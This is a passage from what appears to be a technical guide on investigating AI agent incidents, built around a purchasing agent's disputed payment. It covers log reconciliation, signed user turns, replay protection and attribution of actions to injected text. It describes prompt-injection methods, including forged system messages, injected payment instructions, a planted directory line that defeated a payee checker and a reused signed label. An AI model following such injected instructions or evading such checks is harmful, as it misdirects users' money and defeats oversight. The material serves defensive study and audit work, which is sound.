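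That is a good argument for keeping all the fields, but it also shows that the test closely matched the design. The same people chose the fields and the faults, and each fault left evidence in a field intended to catch it. Faults in real use may not leave evidence in any of them. Shah and Kathrotia say that the design still needs testing on live agents. Their design also excludes a compromised harness, which could write false transfer records, so the 98.3% wouldn't apply in that case.

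### Comparing records from different parties

Log reconciliation compares two or more records of the same events to find what is missing, added or changed. It can expose a dishonest harness if someone else keeps one of the records.

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe a version built at Oracle for an agent that investigates technical faults. The agent writes its own account of each step, while three programs that it can't switch off record its tool calls, shell commands and file changes. After the run, a script looks for steps that appear in only one of the records and compares the tool names and inputs of the rest. In their example, the agent reported searching the Montreal region when it had sent a request for Ashburn. The script combines the results into a score from 0 to 1. Vispute and Kadam say empirical validation is still under way.

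*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) takes a simpler approach to the same problem, in which the software that runs the tools issues exactly one signed receipt per call. The agent invented any call it mentions that has no receipt, and left out any call that has a receipt but that it never mentions.

Both systems check the agent against its own company's software, which an insider might control. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes having the service that receives a request sign the receipt instead. In the payment example, that service is the bank, which already keeps its own record of transfers.

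With records from the harness, the model's provider and the tool server, reconciliation takes five steps:

1. Get each record directly from the party that keeps it. A copy of the provider's log that has passed through the harness is not independent.
2. Convert the content to a standard form before hashing it, and keep the original. Otherwise, harmless differences in formatting look like tampering. In the study of altered commands, Yang and colleagues found that comparing the text directly flagged 15 of 35 pairs as changed even though both versions meant the same thing.
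3. Match entries by identifier, such as the provider's request number, the tool call's number or the bank's transaction reference. Match what is left by type and time, allow for differences between the clocks, and treat these matches as less certain.
4. Compare the hashes of each matched pair.
5. Classify every entry that has no match or a different hash.

| Mismatch | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
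| The harness has a model turn that the provider doesn't | Someone added the turn, or the provider's copy has expired |
| The provider has a response that the harness doesn't | Someone deleted the entry, or the harness crashed before saving it |
| The harness has a call that the tool server doesn't | The call never arrived, or someone invented it |
| The tool server has a call that the harness doesn't | Someone acted outside the harness or deleted the entry |
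| Both have the entry, but the hashes differ | The harness rewrote it, something changed it on the way, or someone edited it later |
| The content matches, but the order or time differs | The clocks disagree, the harness retried the call, or someone moved the entry |

The transfer records help with the last step. If the hashes differ and the harness recorded a compaction or the removal of a password at that point, the investigator can check whether this innocent explanation accounts for the difference. Without such a record, the difference remains suspicious.

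The first row covers the forged version of entry 48. The bank's record would confirm the payment, but the provider would have no response containing the call.

### Entries 12 and 40

If the provider has kept its copies of the requests and responses, the owner first looks for entry 12 in the request the harness sent right after that entry. If the rule is there with the same hash, the model received it in those words. If it is missing from every request up to the compaction, either the harness failed to send it or someone added it to the history later, perhaps to make the payment look like the agent's fault. A checkpoint from the end of the run could distinguish the two, since a history with a rule added later would not match it.

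Checking entry 40 requires three copies of the summary. A model wrote the summary, so the provider has the original response. The provider also has the request that led to the payment, which contains the summary as the agent received it. The third copy is entry 40 in the stored history. The owner compares the hashes of the three copies and then reads each distinct version to see whether it contains the rule about phoning.

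| Summary as first written | Summary in the payment request | Entry 40 as stored now | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | No rule | No rule | Compaction lost the rule |
| Rule | No rule | No rule | The harness or a person removed the rule before the agent paid |
| Rule | Rule | No rule | Someone removed the rule from the history afterwards, and the agent had paid despite having it |
| No rule | No rule | Rule | Someone added the rule afterwards, and the agent had paid without it |

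In the first three cases, entry 40 looks exactly the same in the stored history. An agent that reads only that history can't tell whether it broke the rule or didn't have it at the time.

Hashes show which copies differ, but someone still has to judge whether a summary contains the rule. For example, the summary "The owner is careful about new accounts" keeps some of the meaning but omits the instruction to phone. A model can make this judgement, but it should get only the rule and the summary, not the supplier's web page.

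The owner may be unable to get copies from the provider, because the company used a stateless API or the storage period has passed. The owner can then use the bank's record to confirm the amount, the account and the time, but nothing about the summary. If the accountant received a checkpoint at the end of the run and entry 40 still matches it, the owner can rule out the two cases in which someone edited the history afterwards. To distinguish the other two, the owner needs the original response from the model that wrote the summary, and if only the harness saved that response, the owner has to trust the harness.

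## Signing user turns and other messages

The harness's and provider's records can show which words reached the model, but not that the owner wrote "Approved, pay it". A digital signature can come much closer to showing who wrote it. A program computes the signature from the message and a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder approved that exact message. If the owner's phone signs the message before the harness receives it, neither the harness nor an employee with database access can produce a valid signature for words the owner never sent.

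### How to sign a turn

Suppose the owner's phone holds the private key, and a checking program that sits in front of the model has the public key. Signing entry 47 takes four steps:

1. The phone fixes the exact bytes of the message. A signature covers bytes rather than words, and the "é" in a supplier's name has two standard encodings that look identical on a screen. If the harness later switches encodings or trims a space, a genuine signature will fail.
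2. The phone adds the sender, the conversation's identifier, the turn number, the time and a hash of the previous turn. It also marks where each field ends. Otherwise, conversation 1, turn 23 and conversation 12, turn 3 would both come out as "123".
3. The phone signs the result.
4. The checking program verifies the signature before the text reaches the model. It also compares the identifier, turn number and hash with its own record of the conversation, checks that the time is recent, and marks the turn number as used.

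In symbols, with m for the complete message and σ for the signature:

m = (sender, conversation, number, time, H(previous turn), text)

σ = Sign(private key, m)

Each field stops a different attack.

| Attack | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Editing the message | The signature doesn't match the text |
| Moving the message within the conversation | The turn number and the hash of the previous turn are wrong |
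| Sending the message a second time (replay) | The checking program has already accepted that turn number |
| Copying the message into another conversation | The conversation identifier is wrong |
| Holding the message back and delivering it later | The time is too old |
| Changing the turn that the message answered | The hash of the previous turn is wrong |

An attacker can't correct the fields, because the signature covers them too. But a copied message still has a valid signature, so a program that checked only the signature would miss every attack except the first.

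The hash of the previous turn is especially useful for entry 47, because "pay it" is unclear without the proposal it answers. If entry 46 was the agent's proposal to pay a particular account, the hash ties the approval to that account. The phone has to compute this hash from the text it shows the owner. If the harness supplies the hash instead, the owner may be signing an answer to a different proposal from the one shown.

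### Why the model shouldn't do the checking

Verifying a signature typically means doing exact arithmetic on numbers with dozens or hundreds of digits, and one wrong digit makes the result wrong. A model could call a program to do it, but the answer would come back as text in the context, and anyone who can put text there can write "signature verified". Models already judge a text's source partly by how it sounds. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) points out that labels like "signature verified" are natural-language claims, so they work only if the model accepts them.

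In an example from Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), a bug report ends with a forged system message claiming that the user is a maintainer and has "pre-authorized" access to the project's secrets. Microsoft's experimental feature FIDES counters such attacks by keeping trust labels in separate data, which ordinary code checks before a tool runs. Once untrusted text has entered the context, the code either blocks any tool that the developer has closed to untrusted input or asks a person to approve the call.

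In the purchasing agent, reading the supplier's page would lock the payment tool, and the owner's signed approval could unlock it. One weakness is that FIDES by default trusts data from any tool the developer forgot to label.

Forged source labels don't always fool an agent. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested three models with false warnings that could make an agent abandon a harmless task. The agents checked the warnings against an official record, and they gave up 0%, 20% and 7% of the time when the labels were forged, compared with 0%, 27% and 0% when the labels were truthful. When the attacker changed the record instead, they gave up 100%, 93% and 93% of the time, which was the right response to what the record then contained. Checking a record therefore makes an agent harder to fool, as long as nobody can tamper with the record.

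Code can make the same mistake as a model if it trusts a text's format. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran the policy checker mentioned earlier, whose broad rules flagged many harmless runs, and also tested a more precise rule on recorded runs of a banking agent. This rule flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared in a recipient or sender field of earlier account data. It caught 403 of 576 successful attacks and flagged 6 of 25 harmless runs.

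The researchers then added one line to each flagged run, naming the attacker's account in the format of a directory entry. The rule now accepted the payee as known in 94.0% of the 403 runs. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99.0% of 203 runs. Quoting or forwarding the line worked just as well, but mentioning the account in ordinary prose never worked. The replay used no model, so the failures came entirely from the checking program.

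The fix was to accept a payee only if the name came back in response to a lookup the agent had made. The planted line was not a response to any lookup, so its success rate fell to zero. Detection and false alarms did not change. The two rules gave the same results on clean records, so a test without an attacker would have missed the flaw. Kekatos and colleagues note that the stricter rule still fails against someone who can forge a matching lookup or take over the tool that answers it.

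An attacker can also attach a genuine signature to the wrong message. In a test in *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), a compromised controller took a validly signed "trusted" label from a harmless request for settings and attached it to a call that exported secrets. A program that checked only the label allowed the call, but one that kept its own record of what the agent had read blocked it. For a payment, the signature should cover the account and the amount, so nobody can attach it to another transfer.

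### From a secret word to signed prompts

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024), an early proposal for signing instructions, used a rare string as the signature instead of cryptography. ChatGPT-4 replaced any wording that meant "delete" in a user's instructions with "toeowx", a string that rarely occurs in ordinary text. A second model learned to issue the real deletion command when it received "toeowx" and an invalid one when it received "delete". Attacks written in ordinary language never succeeded against either of the two models tested, but one of the models mishandled some genuine instructions, getting 73.34% correct in the multilingual group.

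"Toeowx" works as a password. It is the same for every deletion, whatever the file, time or conversation, so anyone who sees it once in a log can reuse it in a web page. The test didn't cover this attack, because its attackers didn't know the word. The scheme also relies on the model to check for the word.

In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) give each prompt a cryptographic signature that covers its text, its identifier, a reference to the prompt it came from and a list of permissions. When the agent derives a new prompt from an old one, the new prompt keeps only the permissions that the old prompt, the tool and the organisation all allow. The conversation's state has a sequence number and a hash chain, and code checks each request before a tool runs.

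The main problem for an audit is that the agent's key signs the prompts, even the user's first request. The signature therefore shows that the agent's software recorded certain words as the user's, and that nobody has changed them since. If the agent mistakes an instruction on a web page for the owner's, it can sign the resulting prompt, and the signature will be valid. The permission rules might still stop the action, but a purchasing agent needs permission to pay suppliers, so the rules may not stop a payment that the web page asked for.

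The evidence is also much weaker than the claims. Rajagopalan and Rao report 100% detection and no false positives across six categories of attack, which they call "exhaustive". They describe one representative attack per category, don't give the number of trials or harmless cases, and leave the full evaluation to appendices promised on acceptance. Detecting instructions reworded to hide their purpose depends on a model's estimate of how far a request has drifted from the original. They call this layer advisory in one place but list its guarantee as cryptographic in another.

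The paper's four theorems are sound but modest. Three follow almost directly from the rule that new prompts can't gain permissions, and the fourth from a fixed limit on how many prompts can derive from one another. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that the theorems don't show that the original permissions were sensible.

### One approval, two payments

Even a genuine approval can lead to two payments. The agent sends the 4,800 euros, the bank's confirmation gets lost, and the agent tries again. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do this. It tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, running each combination three times, for 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of them.

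| Uncertain outcome | Runs with a repeated proposal |
|---|---|
| Lost confirmation | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |

These figures show that software has to account for repeated payments, but not how often agents make them in normal use, because every run was designed to have an uncertain outcome.

A single-use token, the usual protection, doesn't prevent a repeated payment. After the first payment uses up the token, software that tracks only tokens will issue a new one for the same approval. Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, instead keeps a lasting record of the action, the user's confirmation and the number of times the action may run. Before the payment, it reserves one use and creates a fixed key for it. Any retry sends the bank the same key, so the bank can return the earlier result rather than pay again.

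In the tests, neither CapLease nor an ordinary server database with the same records allowed duplicates. Both depend on the bank recognising the key. *Agenra* (2026) describes a cruder rule that uses up an approval even if the tool fails. This rule doesn't depend on the bank, but the owner has to approve the payment again after every failure, ideally after checking whether the earlier attempt went through.

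None of this helps if the harness misidentifies who gave the approval. When Xu and colleagues deliberately recorded outside text as having the user's authority, 94.1% of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action.

Current agent software often keeps much weaker records. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an audit of the frameworks that run agents, found approvals stored as unsigned flags and no signed record that an outsider could verify. In five of the set-ups tested, an approved action ran twice if someone rolled back the run and resumed it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that LangChain's approval feature matches approvals to waiting calls by position. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) reports that the agent Goose saves lasting permissions for each tool. If the purchasing agent did the same, a saved permission for one transfer could cover the next.

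An approval is better when it specifies exactly what it allows. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a signed, one-use licence that covers both the approved result and the circumstances in which it was approved. If the owner approves an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier, the licence stops working.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses "mandates" for purchases. The user signs either an exact basket and price or, for purchases made while the user is away, a set of limits. A signed set of limits would show that the owner let the agent spend up to a certain amount, but not that the owner had approved this supplier's new account.

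### Confirming what the model wrote

The owner's signature can't show whether the model produced entry 48, the payment call. Only the provider, or whoever runs the model, can confirm that.

Anthropic's check on reasoning blocks already offers a partial test of whether a history has been altered. An investigator could send back the stored history with its original reasoning and choose the option that returns an error on a mismatch. If the API accepts the request, nothing before the last reasoning block has changed since the model produced that block. If someone had later inserted a payment call before a genuine reasoning block, the API should return an error.

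The test doesn't cover anything after the last reasoning block, and it is useless if the company has discarded the reasoning. If an employee inserts a false turn and removes the old reasoning, any new reasoning blocks will cover the false turn as part of the history. A successful request also doesn't produce a certificate that the owner could show to a bank.

A message authentication code could cover the model's visible reply as well. The provider would compute it with a secret key K and return it with the reply:

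code = MAC(K, H(request), model, time, reply)

The company stores the code. In a dispute, it sends the code and the recorded exchange to the provider, which recalculates the code and compares the two. The provider needs to keep only the key, not the conversation. But the same key creates and checks the codes, so a bank would have to trust the provider's result. With a digital signature, the bank could check for itself. Either method confirms that the model gave this reply to this request, but the request may contain a history the developer invented.

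Without such a code, the provider could run the model again on the recorded request. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole turn is the product of the probabilities of its n tokens:

P(turn) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the provider also kept the random numbers used to pick each token, rerunning the model should reproduce the original turn token by token. Without them, the investigator has only the probability. A very low value for even one token is a reason for suspicion, but a high value is only weak evidence that the turn is genuine. For example, if an earlier turn ends "I'll prepare the transfer now", the payment call may be the obvious continuation whoever wrote it. A forger could also use the same model to write the false turn.

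Recomputation can also cast doubt on genuine turns. Small rounding differences between servers can change which token the model picks when the top candidates are almost equally likely, and all the text after it may differ. The provider also needs the same model version, the same settings and any hidden reasoning, so the method is most practical for a company that runs its own model and saves these details.

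### When a valid signature isn't enough

A thief with the owner's key can sign anything, including a message with a false date. An agent that can operate the owner's computer might be able to trigger a signature without stealing the key. The key should be on a device that the agent can't control, and the device should ask for a fingerprint or PIN before each signature. The owner also has to trust the device's screen, because malicious software could display one account number and have the owner approve a signature for another.

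A user can sign hostile text by accident. If a user pastes a supplier's email into a message and signs it, the signature correctly shows that the user sent those words, but the user may not have wanted the agent to obey them. The app could mark pasted text as a quotation and include the mark in the signed data, though the user would still have to paste the text in the right place.

Web pages normally come without a signature that the agent can store with the text. Even if the supplier signed its page, the signature would show only who published the instruction in entry 31, not that the agent should follow it.

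Signatures also don't survive compaction. The owner could have signed the phoning rule in entry 12, but that signature wouldn't cover the summary in entry 40, so the harness needs to keep the signed original and give it to whatever program enforces the rule. Signed messages can still be deleted, too. If someone deleted the owner's signed withdrawal of the approval, a gap in the turn numbers would reveal the deletion only if a later signed turn survived.

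In ordinary chat, few users have a signing key. They log in, and the chat company records what they type under their account. The company could sign each message as it arrives, which would protect the message from later changes by anyone without the company's key. But the signature would show only that the message came from a logged-in session, and someone else could have typed it on a laptop the user left open. For the purchasing agent, a reasonable compromise is to require its owner's signature only on payments and standing rules.

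### Signatures that have to last

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

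This matters for signed approvals because they may have to serve as evidence for years. If someone eventually computes the owner's private key from the public one, they could forge an approval and date it 2026. The owner could also disown a genuine approval by claiming that someone had forged it. Nobody could tell from the signature alone whether an approval was genuine.

Experts disagree about which signatures are at risk. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had advised operators of sensitive systems to list the algorithms they use. Its examples of algorithms to look for, quoted in *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), include EdDSA, the family that contains the popular signature scheme Ed25519. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the same advice that Ed25519 and other 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly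 weaker than we thought".

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the same alternatives. Garrett likewise notes that an algorithm's absence from the agency's approved list doesn't make it insecure. Opinions differ similarly on RSA, an older scheme. Valsorda thinks it might do as a stopgap. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advises assuming that RSA is affected too.

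A company doesn't need to settle this before it acts. For new approvals, it can use ML-DSA, a signature scheme from the NIST standards. An ML-DSA signature is a few kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for Ed25519, but that hardly matters for a handful of payments a day. A scheme described as post-quantum isn't guaranteed to be secure. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, though no production system was affected. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to change algorithms matters more than trusting any one of them. The approval software should therefore store the name of the algorithm with each signature and allow the algorithm to be replaced without a redesign.

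The company needs to protect older approvals before an attack on Ed25519 becomes practical. It can put them in a hash-chained log now and give the accountant a checkpoint. Someone who later breaks Ed25519 could forge an approval but couldn't make it match the checkpoint. The examples in the agency's advice are all public-key methods, which a hash chain doesn't rely on.

### Entry 47 with a signature

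The owner in the example had no signing key, and a signature added today would show only that the owner approves the payment now. Suppose instead that the company had required a signed approval from the start. The signature check would then give these results:

| What happened | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| The owner sent the message as it stands | Valid signature |
| Someone cut "once you have phoned them" | Signature doesn't match |
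| An employee added the message after the payment | No valid signature |
| The harness filed a sentence from an email as a user turn | No valid signature |
| The agent wrote its own approval | No valid signature |
| A colleague used the owner's unlocked phone and PIN | Valid signature |

The check gives the same result in all three cases without a valid signature, so the owner would still need the logs and the provider's records to find out who was responsible. But the owner could establish the main point, that there was no signed approval, from the check alone. If the payment tool had made the same check, it would have refused the transfer.

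If the signature is valid, the investigator still needs to know what the owner saw before signing. If the owner signed "Approved, pay it" and a hash of entry 46, the investigator has to check the agent's proposal in that entry, which may have described the supplier without mentioning that the account was new. There would be less room for dispute if the owner had signed a message containing the account number and the amount, displayed on their phone. That would show that the owner's key approved 4,800 euros to that account, but not that anyone had phoned the supplier first.

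## Tracing an action back to the text that caused it

A valid signature on entry 47 would show that the owner approved the payment, but not that the agent paid because of the approval. The agent might have paid anyway, because the supplier's web page in entry 31 contained an instruction to do so. Lineage records can show that text from the page reached the model, but they list everything the model was given, whether or not it affected the action. Context attribution estimates how much each part of the context contributed to an action.

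### Suspicious text and causes

How much an investigator can conclude from finding the instruction in entry 31 depends on how often the model follows injected instructions. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran open models on AgentDojo tasks with injections hidden in the tool results. In runs where the model received an injection, the attack succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-8B and 0.4% of the time on GLM-5.2. A model that ignores nearly every injection may have ignored this one too, and paid because the owner told it to.

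Text can also cause a bad result without looking like an attack. Google's AI search summaries once suggested putting glue in pizza sauce because a Reddit joke was in the model's context (Wang, Zou and colleagues, *TracLLM*, 2025). PromptLocate (Jia and colleagues, 2025) searches a context for injected instructions, so it can't find planted falsehoods, as Wang, Geng and colleagues point out in *AttnTrace* (2025). If the supplier's page had only stated a wrong account number, PromptLocate would have had no instruction to find.

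### Removing one passage at a time

Leave-one-out attribution measures how much less likely the recorded action becomes when one passage is missing:

LOO(i) = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C without i)

Here a is the action, C is the full context and i is the passage. The investigator supplies the recorded tool call, so the model doesn't have to repeat the action. The investigator then reads off the probability the model assigns to each token in the call and adds up the logarithms. This requires access to those probabilities, which a company using a closed model may not have.

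Suppose the supplier's instruction appears twice in the context, once on the web page and once in an email that quotes it. The model pays with probability 0.9 if it reads either copy or both, and 0.1 if it reads neither. Removing one copy leaves the probability at 0.9, so leave-one-out wrongly gives each copy a score of zero.

Shapley values avoid this error by averaging a passage's effect over every order in which someone could add the passages to the context. If the web page comes first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the email then adds nothing. If the email comes first, the page adds nothing. The page's average effect is (0.8 + 0) / 2, or 0.4, and so is the email's. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.8. (On the logarithmic scale, each copy gets half of log 9, or about 1.1.)

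For n passages, the general formula is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R with i) − v(R) ]

The sum runs over every set R of passages that doesn't include i. The term v(R) is the probability of the action when the model reads only R, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the passages in which exactly those in R come before i.

Shapley values also have a limitation. Suppose instead that the agent pays only if it has read both the page containing the payment request and the owner's approval. The table compares this case with the two-copies case.

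| | Either text is enough | Both texts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability with one | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The Shapley values are the same whether both texts were needed or either was enough. But removing just one text would have stopped the payment only if both were needed. An investigator should therefore report both scores, or preferably the underlying probabilities.

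### Searching a long context

Exact Shapley values take too much computation for most records. The 60 entries in the purchasing agent's run form about 10¹⁸ possible sets, so programs estimate the values from a limited number of random orders. Even that is slow when the context is long.

TracLLM speeds up the search by scoring groups of passages. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it starts with ten groups of 20, keeps the five groups with the highest scores, splits each in half, and repeats this until only single passages remain. It also averages only the largest effects of each passage, for example the top 20%, because a passage often matters only in combination with certain others. In the example with two copies, this would push each copy's score from 0.4 towards 0.8. That makes the copies easier to find, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect, so they don't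 measure each passage's share of it.

Wang, Zou and their co-authors tested TracLLM on six datasets, 13 attacks and six models. On one set of questions, it found 89% of the texts planted by PoisonedRAG, an attack that adds false documents to a collection the model searches. TracLLM did better than asking a model to cite its sources, partly because injected instructions can make a model cite the wrong ones.

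AttnTrace uses attention weights, the numbers inside a model that determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. It averages only the highest weights in each passage, since most words in an influential passage carry little information. Two copies of an instruction would split the attention between them, so AttnTrace repeats the measurement on random subsets of the context, which often contain only one copy.

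On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents to answer, 95% of the passages AttnTrace named were malicious (its precision), and it named 95% of the malicious passages (its recall). TracLLM scored 80% on both measures. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per case, while TracLLM took more than 100.

AttnTrace needs the model's internal weights. For a closed model such as GPT-5, Wang, Geng and their co-authors suggest running the trace on an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B. This may well locate a planted instruction, but it shows which text influenced Llama, and the purchasing agent's model may have responded to different text. Attention is also an indirect measure of cause, because a model can attend strongly to a passage without following it.

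### Following a chain of tool calls

These methods trace one output to the passages behind it, but an injection may cause several actions. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to download some software and upload it to a code repository. An instruction on the download page leads the agent to register an attacker's access key, read emails, verify an account and then clear its working memory, while continuing the user's task. Someone who notices only the cleared memory still needs to find the access key, which is the real danger. The malicious calls pass no data to one another, so tracing data between calls wouldn't connect them.

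AgentTracer reconstructs the chain in four steps:

1. It starts from the suspicious call and goes back to the nearest earlier user request. Only the part of the log between the two is examined at first.
2. A model reads the agent's recorded reasoning and extracts which web page, email or file led to which call. This gives a graph of the agent's decisions.
3. The software works out what the user's request allowed, with the help of a knowledge base covering 11 kinds of operation. It then checks each call's action, target and conditions against this.
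4. From the suspicious call, it follows the unauthorised steps backwards. If they lead to outside content, it reports that content as the source of an injection. If they don't, it treats the event as a possible mistake by the agent.

Yao and colleagues hid the logs of successful attacks among 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls. AgentTracer identified the exact log line where the malicious text entered in 94.17% of 600 attacks. On 100 attacks, they also compared it with two earlier tracing methods, NeuroTaint and AgentArmor, and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which read the raw logs. All four used the same model.

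| Method | Entry point found | Malicious calls recovered | Recovered calls that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70% | 46.2% | 51.0% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 48.0% | 91.4% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94.1% | 53.6% |
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88.1% | 93.2% |

The Codex result is the closest to what would happen if the owner gave the purchasing agent its log and asked for an explanation. Codex detected an injection in 93% of the cases, but it missed more than half of the malicious calls, and about half of the calls it identified as malicious were harmless.

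False alarms are harder to assess. In 100 logs without an injection, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.52%) as unauthorised. Yao and colleagues didn't run the full trace on these logs, so the figure doesn't show how often AgentTracer would wrongly trace an agent's mistake to a harmless web page.

The method also depends on the agent's reasoning, which providers often discard or encrypt. In a separate test on 100 attacks, the share of entry points found fell from 91% to 74% when the researchers linked calls by their order in time instead. Even when the reasoning is available, it can be misleading. AgentTracer checks that the calls took place, but doesn't test whether the agent would have acted differently without the page.

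AgentTracer would probably miss entry 31. The nearest user request before the payment is entry 47, so it would examine only what came between entries 47 and 48, where it would find an approved payment and no web page.

### What the model registers without mentioning it

Dong and colleagues trained linear classifiers, similar to the role probes described earlier, to recognise when the latest tool result contained an injection. The classifiers' input was the model's activations just before it began its reply. The study covered eight models, the largest of which was Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. On attacks, tasks and system prompts that hadn't appeared in training, the best classifier for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979.

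A model can register an injection in this way without mentioning it in its reasoning. GPT-5.4 reviewed Qwen3-8B's reasoning and next action in 634 turns where the probe had correctly detected an injection. In 30.9% of the turns, the reasoning didn't mention the risk. In another 47.0%, it identified the risk, but the model failed to defend against it. Only 22.1% combined a clear defensive judgement with a safe action. So if the purchasing agent's reasoning doesn't mention the instruction on the supplier's page, that is poor evidence that the instruction had no effect.

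The probe's signal is poor evidence of influence too. GLM-5.2 had a strong signal but almost never followed the injected instructions. Dong and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether an attack on Qwen3-8B would succeed, and these did worse than the probes for exposure. They found that Qwen3-8B could read other models' transcripts and detect the injections about as well as probes on the original models. That is convenient for a company with a closed model, but it only confirms that the transcript contains an injection and doesn't show what the closed model registered.

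To show that a signal causes an action, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the action changes. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *Readable Before Actionable* with activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. In one run, Qwen-2.5-7B was about to call a weather tool, and in the other, a calculator. The researchers had separately found the direction in the activations that distinguishes a command the model should carry out from one it should treat as data. They copied only the part of the state along this direction.

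At layers 8 to 16, the copy never changed the model's choice of tool. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of 100 pairs, while copying everything else changed it in 4% to 7%. A probe could read the distinction at earlier layers than the ones where changing it had a strong effect, so a signal may have no influence on the action at the layer where the probe reads it.

Their tests on AgentDojo are closer to a real investigation. They estimated a different direction from runs where an attack succeeded and runs where it failed, then weakened that direction at chosen places in the text. Weakening it at the injected passage cut the attack's success rate on Qwen from 84.4% to 28.1%, while weakening it at a random place left the rate at 83.3%. The method resembles leave-one-out, but it leaves the text in place and changes only the model's reaction to it.

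The technique needs full access to the model, and the directions don't transfer well. A direction learned from tool outputs had almost no effect on attacks through Slack messages or saved memories. A fixed direction also failed against attackers who adapted to it. Their attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time before the edit and 27.4% after. Yu and colleagues add that a patch shows the model is sensitive to an edit, but doesn't establish how the unedited model reached its decision.

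### Checking the sources before the action

It is better to check what prompted a payment before the money leaves the account. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds a graph of what the agent has read and done, and marks each stretch of text as benign or anomalous. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, the software traces each argument, such as the account number, back to the text that supports it. If any of that text is anomalous, a model checks whether the benign text alone would justify the same argument. Another check compares the whole action with limits taken from the user's request.

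Suppose a user says "pay my latest electricity bill" and the bill contains a hidden instruction to send a second payment to another account as a service charge. A rule that limits the agent to the tools needed for the user's request would allow the second payment, because the user did ask for a payment. ARGUS should block it, since nothing except the hidden instruction supports paying the other account.

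Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on 320 attacks written to fit their surroundings in this way, with GPT-4o-mini as both agent and checker. ARGUS cut the attacks' success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. The agent completed 87.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 92.5%, and used 1.24 times as many tokens. Attackers who knew the whole design raised the success rate only to 5.9%, but they raised it from 2.5% to 15% for instructions passed on by another agent.

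*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) has the agent report the source of every argument. Software then searches the retrieved text for the value, so it can catch an agent that attributes an account number to the user when the number came from an email. A classifier trained on earlier runs allows or blocks most actions. Agent-Sentry checks unclear cases against a list of known values from trusted sources, and then uses a model to compare the action with the user's request. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer set of tests, it blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. Sequeira and colleagues concede that a fake invoice that looks just like a real one may get through.

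Both systems test whether trusted text justifies an action, which is different from finding what caused it. An agent could pay a bill because of an injected instruction even though the user's request would have justified the same payment. This difference hardly matters for preventing attacks, but it matters for investigating them, and ARGUS is less accurate when used to investigate. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, its core components found the entry point of 70% of attacks, the same share as Codex.

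### Blaming a step

Agents also fail without being attacked. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to identify the agent responsible for each failure and the step with the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

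People find this difficult too. Three experts needed 84 hours in total to label the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. Zhang and colleagues' automated methods reached at most 53.5% accuracy for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

The latest results are much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used the results of which others, mark the suspicious ones, and trace where each error came from and what it affected. This method found the exact step in up to 52.7% of the Who&When failures and the right agent in up to 72.3%. The original methods, run on the same recent models, found the exact step in 14.7% to 37.5%, so the gain over 2025 doesn't come only from better models.

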